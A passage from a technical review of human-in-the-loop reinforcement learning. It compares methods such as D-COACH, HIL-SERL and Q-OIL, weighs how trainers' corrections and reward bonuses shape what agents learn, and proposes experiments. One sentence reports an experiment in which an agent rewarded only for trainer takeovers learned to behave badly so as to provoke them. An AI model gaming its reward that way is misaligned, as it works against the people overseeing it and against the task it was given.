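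One version of D-COACH trained on each correction when it arrived and then discarded it. The other version also stored recent corrections, replayed a batch whenever a new one arrived, and replayed another batch every ten steps. A program simulated the trainer, correcting often at first and less often later, and the learning curves average 30 runs. On a pole-balancing task and a simulated car race, the agents with a memory learned much better. Even when 20% of their corrections were wrong, they did better than agents without a memory that received perfect corrections.

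This supports storing suggestions, even those of an unreliable trainer. But the memories in these experiments held only 200 corrections for the pole and 1,000 for the race, so old corrections soon dropped out. Chen and Hickey's memory could hold a wrong suggestion for an entire session. Bootstrapping could also spread the suggestion's effect, which cannot happen when a network only copies corrected actions.

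Ten people also trained D-COACH agents, after about five minutes of practice in each environment. On the pole-balancing task, their agents learned more slowly than agents trained by the error-free program, but much faster than DDPG, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions. Pérez-Dattari and colleagues plotted these results against time because the length of an episode depends on how good the policy is.

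In the car race, one experienced trainer spent about 75 minutes on an agent that then averaged 903 points over repeated evaluations, where 900 counts as solving the task. The published score for a deep Q-network was 343, but it came from another group's work, so the comparison is rough.

In *Towards a Broad-Persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Cruz and Dazeley (2023) tested an earlier form of the method that Liang and Cruz used. The software sorts states into a few clusters and stores the advised action for each cluster, so the agent can repeat old advice in similar situations.

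A program again played the trainer. In the most realistic setting, which Nguyen and colleagues based on an earlier trial with people, it gave advice at 47% of steps, and the advice was right 95% of the time. On pole balancing, agents that reused advice earned an average reward of 183.65, under 3% more than the 178.9 earned by agents that followed each piece of advice once and then discarded it. On a simulated task where a robot navigated past obstacles, reusing advice gave an average of 616 instead of 451, a gain of 37%. Both kinds of agent received advice at almost the same rate, so the gain probably comes from the reuse.

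Few people could supply as much advice as the agents received. On pole balancing, the agents that reused advice received about 41,800 pieces of it over 500 episodes. A person pressing one key per second would need more than 11 hours to give that much. The navigation task used about 8,200 pieces, which would take more than two hours at the same rate.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested a trainer that advised at 24% of steps and was right only 47% of the time, slightly worse than choosing at random between the two actions of the pole-balancing task. Agents with this trainer did worse than agents with no trainer, whether or not they stored the advice. D-COACH's tolerance of 20% wrong corrections therefore has a limit, and neither study finds that limit for raised rewards.

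### Takeovers on real robots

The most impressive results for human data in replay memory come from the robot-learning system HIL-SERL. Luo, Xu and colleagues describe it in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024; published in *Science Robotics* in 2025). They trained it on real robot arms, and a person could take control with a 3D mouse during training.

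HIL-SERL keeps two memories. The first starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the second collects the steps the robot takes during training. Steps taken while the trainer has taken over go into both memories, while steps the robot chose go only into the second. Each training batch takes half its transitions from each memory, so the trainer's share of the batch is at least half and usually more. For example, if takeover steps make up 20% of the second memory, the trainer's share is 60%.

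Takeovers carry no bonus, so they are rewarded only if they lead to success. Before training, the researchers spend around five minutes collecting about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, then train a network to recognise success from camera images. This network gives a positive reward when the task is complete and zero otherwise. Tasks that use the gripper also have a small penalty for each gripper action.

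The arm's movements are continuous, so a policy network produces them and a critic evaluates them. The gripper can only open, close or stay as it is, and a separate deep Q-network learns the values of these three actions. With two grippers, it chooses among nine combinations. At each step, the robot carries out the policy network's movement together with the gripper action that has the highest Q-value. The deep Q-network resembles Chen and Hickey's, but it learns from actions a person really took and their outcomes, so it doesn't test the effect of suggestions that the agent never carries out.

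Training took between 1 and 2.5 hours for nearly every task, including inserting a memory card into a computer, assembling parts of a shelf and fitting a panel to a car dashboard. Fitting a flexible belt around two pulleys took 6 hours. Much of the training time went on resets and pauses. The memory-card session lasted an hour and a half, but the policy learned from 32,000 transitions, which is 53 minutes of movement at ten steps a second.

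Robots trained with HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 trials of every individual task and took an average of 5.4 seconds per attempt. Robots that learned by imitation averaged a 49.7% success rate and 9.6 seconds per attempt. On most tasks, the imitation method used the same number of episodes and a similar number of takeovers, so the difference comes from how the robots used the human data. Even with no failures in 100 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3%. The trials also tested only finished policies, so they don't show how often a new training session would produce one as good.

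On three tasks, Luo and colleagues removed parts of the human input:

| Human input | Memory card | Car dashboard | Flipping an object in a pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 demonstrations, no takeovers | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Full HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The robots without takeovers had about ten times the usual number of demonstrations, so a shortage of human data can't explain their failures. Takeovers were valuable because they showed what to do in situations that the robot's own mistakes had created. For the flipping task, however, demonstrations were enough, and Luo and colleagues describe takeovers there as difficult and undesirable. For Jenga whipping, where the robot knocks a block out of a tower with a whip, they used 30 demonstrations and no live corrections.

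The robots with no human input never succeeded, so there is no training time to compare with HIL-SERL's. As with the left turn, human input made the behaviour possible within the available time, but no one can calculate how much it sped up learning.

Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task for the robot, especially early in training, because the critic then overestimates values and training can become unstable. They found that the robot improved faster when the person made specific corrections and otherwise let it explore. In their sessions, the proportion of steps under human control eventually fell to zero as the robot improved.

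### A fair test of raised rewards

None of these experiments isolates the effect of raising the reward for an action the agent did not carry out. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Human Assistance*, Taylor, Nissen and colleagues (2021) say that a method with a teacher should speed up learning, prevent the teacher's mistakes from harming the agent's final performance, and require little advice and mental effort from the teacher. A test of Chen and Hickey's method should therefore measure how much advice and effort the trainer contributes, as well as how much the car improves.

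It needs more than two groups of cars:

| Group | What happens at each suggestion | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | The memory receives nothing extra | Baseline |
| No bonus | The memory receives the suggested action with an ordinary reward | Effect of the extra entries |
| Bonus | The memory receives the suggested action with a raised reward | Effect of the bonus |
| Random action | The memory receives a random action with a raised reward | Effect of the trainer's knowledge |
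| Carried out | The car takes the suggested action, and the memory receives the real result | Value of a true outcome |

The comparison needs the group without a bonus, because the raised reward is unnecessary if that group learns the left turn as quickly as the group with the bonus. It also needs the random-action group, because a bonus on any action encourages the car to try it, and some of the benefit may come from this extra exploration rather than from the trainer's judgement.

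Trainers respond to what the car does, so two live sessions never produce the same suggestions. Researchers can reuse the same suggestions by recording them. Each trainer supervises one car while the software saves every suggestion with its images and step number. The researchers then train new networks and insert the recorded entries at the same steps, with the reward bonus for one group and without it for the other. Only the reward differs between the groups, and training more networks takes no more of the trainers' time. The recorded entries should go into a separate memory.

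Recorded suggestions weren't made in response to a new car's mistakes, so a live test should follow. At the start of each session, the software can randomly set the bonus to zero or its full value. The trainer shouldn't know which, because a trainer who expects the bonus to work may try harder when it is on.

Every group gets the same number of environment steps, for example 50,000, and the same number of training batches. Equal numbers of episodes would favour the better car, because it survives longer and so collects more experience per episode.

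Every 5,000 training steps, the researchers copy the network and let the copy drive from the same 20 starting points, with no suggestions, learning or random actions. They score it on the environment's own reward, without clipping or bonuses, and store nothing from these drives in the replay memory. The main result is the number of training steps each network needs to reach a score chosen in advance. The researchers record a network that never reaches this score as taking longer than the whole run, and can then compare the groups by their medians.

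The results should also include the final score and a separate count of successful left turns, since a car can learn the trainer's turn without getting better at the task. After the last suggestion, training should continue for perhaps another 20,000 steps before a final test, to show whether the behaviour lasts once the suggestions stop.

For each trainer, the researchers train at least five networks per group from different random starts and average each group's scores. Each trainer then counts as one observation. If the bonus has no effect, the results from five trainers will still all favor the same group by chance once in 16 tests. With eight trainers, this happens once in 128.

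The trainers should include people who are not researchers. Taylor and colleagues cite a study in which people without a robotics background taught robots by keyboard in significantly different ways from roboticists, and these differences affected how well some algorithms worked. They also caution that no one yet knows how well programs that simulate trainers represent real people. Such programs are useful for ruling out bad settings with little effort, but the conclusion must be based on sessions with people.

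Measurements of human effort should include all the time a trainer spends practising and watching, as well as the number of key presses. Taylor and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with simulated football in which three minutes of human guidance saved seven hours of training. Some robotics researchers now report human effort as a separate result. *Human-Guided Online Reward Adaptation* (2026) reports a 28% reduction in human effort across six tasks on real robots.

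Suggestions could easily fail this part of the test. Suppose they cut the training a car needs from 40,000 steps to 25,000. At ten steps a second, this saves 25 minutes of driving, but the trainer has to watch for 42 minutes. That would not be worthwhile in a simulator that can run overnight unattended, but it would be on a real car, where somebody has to sit behind the wheel anyway.

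## When one trainer's habits outweigh the task

Chen and Hickey warned in their conclusion that a trainer could "over-train" the car by making too many suggestions before seeing any improvement in its driving. They named clearer instructions and a better order for training on suggestions as possible remedies, but tested neither.

The problem begins with the delay between a key press and its effect. After ten minutes of driving, the memory holds about 6,000 entries. The program then takes 75 seconds on average to draw a new suggestion for the first time, and a single draw changes the network only slightly. Meanwhile the car may reach the junction several more times and drive straight on, and a trainer who sees no change will probably press again. *Multi-Channel Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Tasks* (Koert, Kircher and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which people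 became annoyed when a learning program did not respond directly to their feedback.

In the earlier junction example, three suggestions made the car turn left, and two more ordinary left turns reversed the change. If the trainer presses twelve times before the car first turns, the value of turning left settles at 2.9 instead of 2.08. It then takes 31 more ordinary left turns to bring it back below 2.0, the value of going forward. The extra presses do no harm if left is the better route, but if it is worse, the car repeats the mistake about 30 times. This is overweighting, where the trainer's input changes the policy so much that the car does worse on the task's own reward.

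A display of the network's current values would give the trainer earlier feedback. After two suggestions the car still drives forward, but the trainer could watch the value of "left" rise from 1.4 towards 1.9 and stop pressing.

Chen and Hickey do not report testing their method with more than one trainer, and no later study appears to have done so. The evidence on trainers' habits comes from related methods, in which people or programs take control of an agent or score its actions.

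### Wrong, mistimed and personal suggestions

A wrong suggestion, such as a left turn into a dead end, is worse than the car's own choice. Once the car tries the turn, ordinary transitions with the real reward begin to dilute the bonus.

A mistimed suggestion pairs a good action with the wrong image. If the trainer wants a left turn at the junction but the program stores an image from a second later, the network learns to turn left into whatever is beyond the junction. Experience can correct this as well, but the junction still has no suggestion, so the trainer may make the suggestion again with the same delay.

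A trainer may have a habit of suggesting one of several equally good actions. If there is room to pass a parked van on either side, for example, one trainer may always suggest the left. Experience never corrects this habit, because both sides earn the same reward. The habit is harmless on its own, but it does damage if the network applies it to a van with room only on the right, or if two trainers disagree. Suppose one trainer's suggestions favour left ten metres before the van and another's favour right at five metres. The car may start towards the left, switch and hit the van.

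The remedy also depends on the habit, and a harmless preference needs none. Giving a trainer less weight limits the damage from wrong suggestions, but it wastes good advice that came at the wrong time.

*An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of wrong advice in Mountain Car, a task where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The environment gives a reward of −1 for every step until the car reaches the top. A simulated trainer added 1 to the reward when the car accelerated in its direction of travel and subtracted 1 when it did the opposite. Bignold and colleagues created 36 such trainers, varying how often each gave advice and how often the advice was right, and ran 100 experiments with each.

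Performance fell quickly as the advice became less accurate, and the largest drop came when accuracy reached 40%. This is because, if the trainer is right with probability p, a good action earns 2p − 2 on average and a bad one earns −2p. At 60% accuracy these are −0.8 and −1.2. At 40% the two values swap, so bad actions earn more. When the trainer is always wrong, a bad action earns 0 at every step, so the car gains nothing by reaching the top.

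Bignold and colleagues point out that their agent cannot tell the trainer's rewards from the environment's and cannot recover while the trainer keeps giving wrong scores. Chen and Hickey's memory also stores both kinds of reward in the same field, but the car's own driving dilutes old suggestions once the trainer stops. The experiment also gives a reason to stop early, because a small amount of accurate advice helped a lot and further advice added less and less.

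### How good real corrections are

The most detailed measurements of real trainers come from Teegavarapu and colleagues. Their eight participants, all familiar with remote control of robots, supervised 24 training runs totaling about 200,000 transitions. They used a 3D mouse to take over the robot, and controlled it in about 40,000 of those transitions. To judge the participants' actions, the researchers trained a reference policy and value estimates for each task.

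Takeovers followed a plateau or a fall in the estimated value of the robot's situation, and were not usually a response to a single bad action. The robot's latest action was about as good, relative to the best available, when people intervened as when they didn't. A rule based on stalled progress identified 61% of takeovers in held-out data, compared with 45% for a rule based on the quality of the current action. But only 17.5% of the moments flagged by the stalled-progress rule were real takeovers, so stalled progress explains only part of people's timing.

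If trainers behave the same way with key presses, their suggestions will cluster where the car is already stuck, some time after the decision that caused the trouble.

The corrections themselves were often poor:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Estimated steps to the goal after a human correction, relative to the best action | 3.16 times |
| The same ratio for full demonstrations | 1.91 times |
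| Takeovers that made slower progress than the reference policy, or none | 83.0% |
| Takeovers that lost ground | 30.1% |
| Corrections with a higher estimated value than the robot's own action | 51.8–69.9%, depending on the person |

The researchers calculated the steps behind the two ratios from state values rather than counting them. Their tasks give a reward only at the goal, so each remaining step multiplies a state's value by the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a value of 0.82 means the goal is about 20 steps away, and 0.53 means about 63.

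The figure of 3.16 is hard to take literally because the estimate assumes perfect play after the action being judged. A single poor movement 20 steps from the goal should add only a few steps, unless, for example, it drops the object. Much of the average may come from movements close to the goal, where one wasted step is a large fraction of the total, or from errors in the reference estimates. The comparison with demonstrations is more informative because the researchers judged both the same way.

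Differences between people matter most when corrections earn a raised reward, because a fixed bonus would reward everyone's corrections equally. About 48% of the least reliable participant's corrections were no better than what the robot was about to do, compared with about 30% for the most reliable participant.

Some of these apparent mistakes may have been preferences. In the states where people had intervened, the robot's final policy chose different actions, with estimated values at least as high as those of the people's actions. Yet people and robot both succeeded about 70–80% of the time. Teegavarapu and colleagues think the people and the robot had settled on different solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. A person cannot see the robot's whole policy and may push it towards another solution when it is halfway through its own. Value estimates based on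 one solution may also be too low for the other.

To test how much a trainer's skill matters, the researchers replaced people with programs at four skill levels. The weakest succeeded in 42–58% of attempts, depending on the task, and the best always succeeded. With the perfect trainer, most learning methods did well, including those that simply imitate. With weaker trainers, Q-OIL, which rewards takeovers but restricts how far the bonus spreads, had the highest success rate, and its lead was largest with the weakest trainer. The weaker programs were generally unskilled, so the test does not cover real trainers, who can be highly skilled and still have a strong habit.

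The timing of simulated corrections can also change which method looks best. Four people supervised six learning methods on two tasks, and a program that intervened when progress stalled produced the same ranking of methods as they did. Programs that intervened at random, or in response to single poor actions, produced different rankings. Simulated trainers used to test for overweighting should therefore imitate when people intervene as well as how often people are wrong.

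### How much timing varies

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GAINS*, measured timing separately from skill. They collected 100 videos of a robot failing at 52 tasks. Two operators watched every video five times and marked when they would step in. The robot did the same thing at each viewing, so any difference between one operator's marks for the same video came from the operator.

More than half of the marks differed by over 10 frames, or a third of a second. For the less consistent operator, 39% differed by 20 to 50 frames and 13% by more than 100, which is over 3.3 seconds. In a program that makes ten decisions a second, 100 frames of video span 33 stored images. A car travelling at 30 km/h covers about 28 metres in that time, enough to drive right through a junction.

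A designer can correct a constant delay by attaching each suggestion to an earlier image, but this doesn't correct variation in the delay. That variation matters more for suggestions than for takeovers, because the memory pairs a late suggestion with an image the trainer never meant, whereas it still pairs a late takeover with the image at which the robot carried out the action. In a simulator, the program could pause after a key press and let the trainer pick the right image from the last few seconds, though this would make the session longer.

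The study had only two operators, so it cannot show how much people in general differ. Its participants also knew how each video would end after the first viewing, and they marked moments without having to correct anything. A trainer watching a live car might be more or less consistent.

### Learning how far to trust each trainer

When several people train the same agent, software can try to work out who is reliable. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, did this with trainers who judge each action as right or wrong. Every trainer has a consistency C, the probability that a judgement is correct. Suppose a trainer has approved of steering left in some state twice more often than disapproved, and has not judged the other actions. The method then multiplies the odds of choosing left over any other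 action by

(C/(1 − C))²

If C is 0.8, this factor is 16. If the trainer is guessing and C is 0.5, the factor is 1 and the judgements have no influence. If C is 0.2, the factor is 1/16, so the trainer's approval counts against the action. With several trainers, the method multiplies their factors together.

The software has to estimate C as it runs, starting from 0.5. It uses the agent's own experience and the trainer's feedback to estimate how likely each action is to be the best, then calculates how often the trainer's judgements fit that estimate, and repeats the two steps.

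Yamagata and colleagues tested the method in a Pac-Man game on a 5 by 5 grid. Eight simulated trainers had consistencies between 0.2 and 0.9, and each gave feedback about a fifth of the time. The estimates of the trainers' consistencies converged to the true values, and the agent collected more reward than one without feedback or one that assumed a consistency of 0.8 for every trainer. In tests with a single trainer, wrongly assuming 0.8 did severe harm.

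A trainer with a consistency of 0.2 was about as useful as one with 0.8, because the method learned to reverse the trainer's judgements of whether an action was correct. Reversal would only partly work for suggestions, because knowing that a suggestion to turn left is bad doesn't establish whether the car should go forward or right.

Guo, Norman and Gerding (2022), in *MTIRL*, judge trainers by how well they agree with one another. A trainer's trust is

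(A + 1)/(A + D + 2)

where A and D count how often the trainer agreed and disagreed with the combined answer, and clear-cut answers count for more. A new trainer starts at 0.5, and one with 8 agreements and 2 disagreements has a trust of 0.75.

Suppose a trainer with a trust of 0.9 approves of an action and two others, each with a trust of 0.6, disapprove. A majority vote rejects the action, and so does a vote weighted by trust, which gives approval only 43%. Bayes' rule, however, gives an 80% probability that the action is good, because the probability of these three judgements is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the action is good and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if it is bad.

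MTIRL combines the weighted vote with the Bayesian result and relies more on the Bayesian result as evidence about the trainers accumulates. If the weighted vote still counts for a tenth, the final probability is 76%. The system then rewards the action, but the next time the agent meets the same situation, there is a 47% chance that it will ask the trainers again. This lets it correct early mistakes without asking about everything twice.

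Guo and colleagues tested the combined rule with 50 simulated trainers and 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Each trainer had a 10% chance of answering any given question, so the agent received about five answers per question. The rule was more accurate than a majority vote, a weighted vote or the Bayesian calculation alone. In a separate grid task, asking again about doubtful answers brought the agent's policy closer to the best one.

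This approach is weak when the trainers share a habit. Guo and colleagues assume that more than half of them are better than chance. If most make the same mistake, a trainer who rightly disagrees is trusted less. The method also has little evidence for judging who is right when only two trainers disagree, and it cannot assess a trainer who works alone.

Yamagata and colleagues' method can assess a single trainer because it compares the trainer's advice with the agent's own experience. But in Chen and Hickey's system, raised rewards would distort that standard. A trainer who suggested left often enough would raise that action's estimated value and then appear to have been right. A designer could avoid this by judging trainers with a separate network that never trains on injected transitions.

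Both methods also treat only one action as correct, so they may underestimate how far to trust a trainer who prefers an equally good alternative. They keep records for each state, which does not work directly with camera images because these almost never repeat. Neither method adds anything to a replay memory. A designer could use trust estimates to decide how often to sample each trainer's suggestions, but the program would have to record which trainer made each one.

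Another option is to let the agent question its trainer. Koert and colleagues gave a robot a growing "self-confidence", so that after an initial learning phase it could challenge advice that contradicted what it had learned. Twenty inexperienced people trained it on two tasks, one designed to study partly wrong advice. The advice sped up learning on both tasks, but some people did not accept the robot's questions or alternative proposals, particularly if they did not understand how it was learning. A program that rejects suggestions therefore needs to explain why, or trainers may respond with more suggestions.

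### When a program does much of the correcting

A learned program can take over some of the work of correcting a robot, but it can also repeat one person's habits on a larger scale. *UniIntervene* (2026) describes such a program for a robot arm. The program intervenes when the estimated value of the robot's situation stops rising for several steps. It searches a memory of earlier sessions for the most similar situation, chooses a better state that followed that situation as the goal, and steers the robot towards it. The steering policy imitates movements from those sessions, and the resulting transitions enter the replay memory.

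Across five tasks, people controlled 14.6% of the robot's steps, compared with 34.3% in HIL-SERL, the takeover system the program builds on. The average success rate rose from 81% to 88%. With 20 test attempts per task, chance alone could produce an increase of that size, so the reduction in human work is the clearer result.

If one operator supplied the earlier sessions, the program can reproduce that operator's habits whenever it intervenes. Its memory holds only 120 to 240 examples per task, and the program uses only the closest match. The filter that selects good examples may not remove these habits, because it relies on a value estimate trained partly on successful episodes, where each step's target rises steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. A needless detour in a successful episode can therefore be scored as progress. *UniIntervene* does not report a test for this bias.

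The program also makes a person's influence harder to measure, because its corrections come from what people did earlier but do not count as human steps. In its successor, *UniIntervene++*, people controlled only 0.77% of steps, and the robot succeeded in about 90% of attempts. But one of its two forms of automatic help steers the robot back to a path from a successful demonstration, and the results go into both the ordinary memory and the demonstration memory. The demonstrator's influence on the training data could therefore be far greater than 0.77%.

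The successor regularly tests how much the robot has learned by letting it act without help, and lengthens these tests after repeated passes. The robot passes by completing the task or by making enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far from it. If it has found an equally good route that takes longer than the test, it may fail and receive more help towards the demonstrated one. To detect a trainer's habits, a designer needs a test based on the task's own reward.

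### Checks for overweighting

Overweighting of the trainer's suggestions is clearest when the task reward falls while agreement with the trainer rises. Agreement is how often the network ranks the suggested action highest. Regular test drives without suggestions measure the task reward.

| Agreement | Task reward | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The suggestions help, or at least do no harm |
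| Rises | Falls | Overweighting |
| Falls | Rises | The car has found something better than the suggestions |
| Falls | Falls | Another problem, such as unstable training |

Overweighting the trainer's suggestions may only slow the network's improvement, so it is useful to compare it with a network trained without suggestions. Where a trainer can take control, episodes completed with the trainer's help should not count as successes. In their tests on real robots, Zhang and colleagues counted every episode with human help as a failure and assigned it the maximum length.

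The designer should also look for values that the task could never pay. If the largest possible reward per step is R and an episode has m steps left, no correct value can exceed

R(1 − γᵐ)/(1 − γ)

With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and 100 steps left, the limit is about 63, so an estimate of 80 must be wrong. An estimate with a smaller error can stay below the limit. To find such an error, the designer can compare the estimates with the discounted rewards the car collects in test drives.

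Deep Q-networks can overestimate values even without a trainer, so an excessive value does not prove that a trainer caused it. Zhang and colleagues saw robots repeatedly return to bad states even after people had corrected them there. They blame inflated values, which they attribute to several causes, including too many updates for the amount of new data. Where the error occurs can help identify its cause. If values are too high mainly in the states leading up to the trainer's suggestions, and a network trained without suggestions does not have the same error, the bonus has probably spread. Teegavarapu and colleagues saw this in a 20 by 20 grid, where bonuses for a noisy adviser's corrections raised the values of all the states the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck.

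Suggestions that bunch in a few places deserve attention as well. Bignold and colleagues note that people tend to advise on the parts of a task they know and neglect the rest. To measure bunching, the designer can group similar images into places and calculate

1/(p₁² + p₂² + …)

where each p is one place's share of the suggestions. If a trainer makes 120 of 200 suggestions at one junction and 10 at each of eight other places, the result is about 2.6. The suggestions are as concentrated as if the trainer had divided them equally among two or three places. This may be reasonable if the junction is difficult. It is a warning sign if the trainer keeps pressing there after the car has learned the turn, or if the car begins to visit the junction more often without earning more from the task.

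The most direct check is to retrain the network without one trainer's samples. If every suggestion is labeled with its trainer's name, the designer can reuse the recorded suggestions as in the earlier test of the bonus, leaving out that trainer's. The new network must still do its own driving during training, because networks that learn only from another's experience often fail to learn. With five trainers and five random starts for each version, this takes 30 runs, including five with everyone's suggestions.

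If the task reward rises when the designer leaves out one trainer's samples, those samples may have been harmful. But leaving out a very active trainer also reduces the total number of suggestions, so a fair comparison needs further runs that remove the same number at random from the other trainers. If the reward stays the same but the car now passes parked vans on the other side, the omitted trainer had a harmless preference. If leaving out either of two trainers raises the reward, each may have given sound advice that conflicted with the other's.

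## Limiting the bonus so that it guides without changing the goal

A designer can prevent much of this damage by limiting which values a bonus can change. In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) describe a preliminary experiment without such a limit. They gave the agent a reward of 1 for every step under the trainer's control and no reward from the task. However much the trainer helped, the agent learned only to behave badly, because bad behaviour made the trainer take over, which brought the reward.

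Q-OIL is the most similar recent method to Chen and Hickey's raised reward because it also adds a positive bonus to takeovers. But in Q-OIL, the robot carries out the trainer's actions, so every bonus applies to a step with a real outcome, and a second critic keeps the bonus from spreading to earlier states.

### One critic for the task, one for the bonus

Q-OIL stores the task's reward r and the bonus b in separate fields. The bonus is a fixed positive number for steps under the trainer's control and zero for all others. Two critics then train on the same transitions. The task critic has the usual target:

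y_task = r + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

The optimistic critic has the bonus as well:

y_opt = r + b + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

Here a′ is the action the current policy would choose in the next state. Because the robot's movements are continuous, a separate policy network supplies a′, and it learns to choose actions with a high Q_opt. Both targets use Q_task, not Q_opt, to value a′, so they don't carry a bonus added to Q_opt back to earlier states.

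Suppose a trainer takes over and steers right whenever the car gets close to a fence. With γ = 0.9 and no other rewards nearby, steering right at the fence has a true value of 2.0. One step earlier, going straight has a true value of 2.2, and drifting towards the fence has a true value of 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.8. The bonus is 1, and every stored record of steering right at the fence comes from a takeover.

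| Action | True value | Single critic with the bonus | Optimistic critic in Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer right at the fence | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Drift towards the fence, one step earlier | 1.8 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Go straight, one step earlier | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

A single critic values the drift using its own inflated 3.0, which gives 0.9 × 3.0 = 2.7, so the car chooses to steer towards the fence. The optimistic critic uses the task critic's 2.0, which gives 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.8, so the car stays in its lane. If the car ends up at the fence anyway, the bonus still favours steering right.

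The separation also stops bonuses from adding up. With γ = 0.99 and a bonus of b = 0.025, the setting in most of the tests, a takeover of 20 steps would add about 0.46 to the first step's value with a single critic, but it adds only 0.025 in Q-OIL. The bonus can therefore change which action is chosen only when the actions' task values differ by less than b.

In a task where the only reward is 1 for success, this limit can be expressed as a number of extra steps. When the goal is 20 steps away, a bonus of 0.025 can make the robot prefer an action that delays success by up to three steps. A bonus of 0.5 could make it accept a delay of about 94 steps. Even small losses add up if the trainer has the same bad habit in many places, so the two critics limit the bonus's influence but do not make every bad habit harmless.

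### What happens when the critics share the bonus

The agent that bonuses left stuck in the 20 by 20 grid used a single set of values. When Teegavarapu and colleagues repeated the test with separate values, the task values rose clearly towards the goal and the agent reached it. This is their closest test to a deep Q-network because the agent used ordinary Q-learning, although a grid of 400 cells is far easier than driving from camera images.

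They also varied the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5 on three simulated robot tasks. Q-OIL's success rate hardly changed across this range. Without separate critics, the success rate fell as the bonus grew, and the method failed at the high end. The arithmetic above may explain this. At 0.5 per step, a 20-step takeover would add about 9 to a single critic's estimate, while the reward for the whole task is at most 1.

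A program acted as the trainer in this sweep. It took over when progress stalled and used a policy that succeeded in roughly 50–70% of attempts, so its corrections were usually useful. A large bonus might do more harm with a trainer whose actions are consistently wrong.

### Results with people and on robots

In the user test mentioned earlier, four people supervised six methods on two simulated robot tasks, lifting an object and moving a can. Q-OIL had the highest success rates and needed the fewest takeovers. HG-DAgger, which only imitates the trainer's corrections, learned something but did worse.

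HIL-SERL failed to learn within the 8,000 steps allowed for lifting and the 12,000 allowed for the can, but its memory-card policy had learned from 32,000 transitions. The result is evidence that Q-OIL learns faster, but it doesn't show that HIL-SERL would have stayed worse with more training.

Q-OIL learns quickly partly because it imitates the trainer. Its policy has a second training objective, with a weight of 0.1, that makes the trainer's actions more likely. In the user test, this objective made learning faster and more consistent on the longer task.

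One person supervised a real robot arm on three tasks: dropping a pen into a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg. Within 10,000 steps per task, Q-OIL's success rates were 10–50% higher than those of the other methods, with almost 30% less human effort. Each evaluation had only 10 to 20 attempts, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

The two-arm tasks isolate the effect of the bonus better. Both methods started from the same pretrained vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Both left this network unchanged and trained a smaller one to correct its output. They also used the same imitation objective, but the comparison method had no bonus.

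| Task | Success with Q-OIL | Success without the bonus | Steps under human control (Q-OIL / without) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket | 50% of 30 attempts | 0% of 30 | 18.1% / 25.2% |
| Pour coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker | 70% of 10 attempts | 30% of 10 | 10.7% / 23.8% |

Both methods learned the first half of each task, picking up the bottle or handing over the tube. The bonus helped in the second half, where the robot had to stretch the pocket or aim the beans. Chance in the test attempts cannot plausibly explain the backpack result, but for the coffee beans, two equally good policies would differ this much about 18% of the time. The study seems to have trained each method only once per task, so a lucky training run could account for part of either gap.

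### Does the bonus fade?

Teegavarapu and colleagues argue that the bonus's effect fades on its own and eventually leaves no bias in what the robot learns. Q-OIL samples its memory uniformly, so as the trainer steps in less often, transitions with a bonus make up a smaller share of each batch, and the optimistic critic approaches the task critic.

The bonus's influence fades only in the very long run, because the share of samples that carry it falls slowly. The memory holds a million transitions and the longest reported runs lasted 100,000 steps, so no transitions from the trainer's takeovers were discarded. If a trainer controls 1,000 of the first 5,000 steps and none afterwards, the share of samples with a bonus is 20% after 5,000 steps, 10% after 10,000 and 1% only after 100,000. In the two-arm tasks, the trainer's share of all steps was still 11–18% when training ended, so the bonus was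 still influencing the policies that produced the good results.

The overall share is also a poor measure of any one situation. As with suggestions, the bonus fades only where the robot keeps taking the trainer's action on its own, and it keeps its old strength in situations the robot no longer visits.

The imitation objective does not fade, because its weight is fixed and it draws only on stored corrections and any initial demonstrations. Even if the two critics agreed perfectly, it would continue to train the policy to copy the trainer's past actions. A designer who wants the trainer's influence to end should lower both b and the imitation weight on a schedule. Lowering b is easy in Q-OIL because the bonus has its own field, so the program can multiply it by a shrinking factor each time it draws the transition. This is harder in Chen and Hickey's memory, where the bonus is already part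 of the reward.

### An untested version for suggestions

The following adaptation is a proposal, because no published test appears to combine two critics with a deep Q-network and suggestions that the car does not carry out. It uses two networks, Q_task and Q_opt, and stores the suggestions in a separate memory.

```
for an ordinary transition (s, a, r, s′):
    a′     <- action with the highest Q_opt in s′
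    target <- r + γ × Q_task(s′, a′)      (only r if the episode ended)
    train both networks on (s, a) with this target

for a suggestion (s, suggested action):
    target <- Q_task(s, suggested action) + b
    train only Q_opt on this target

to drive: take the action with the highest Q_opt
```

The rule for suggestions does not need the missing next state. In Q-OIL, the optimistic target for a takeover is on average the action's task value plus the bonus b. The task network already estimates that value, so for a suggestion the program can add b to the estimate instead of inventing a reward and an image. The task network never trains on suggestions.

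In the earlier junction example, left is worth 1.4 and forward 2.0, and the memories hold eight ordinary left turns and three suggestions. With a bonus of 2.5, Q_opt settles at about 2.08 for left, as it did with one network, and the car turns left. For the step before the junction, a single network would give a value of 0.9 × 2.08 = 1.87. The new version gives 0.9 × 1.4 = 1.26, which is what the car will actually earn if it goes on to turn left.

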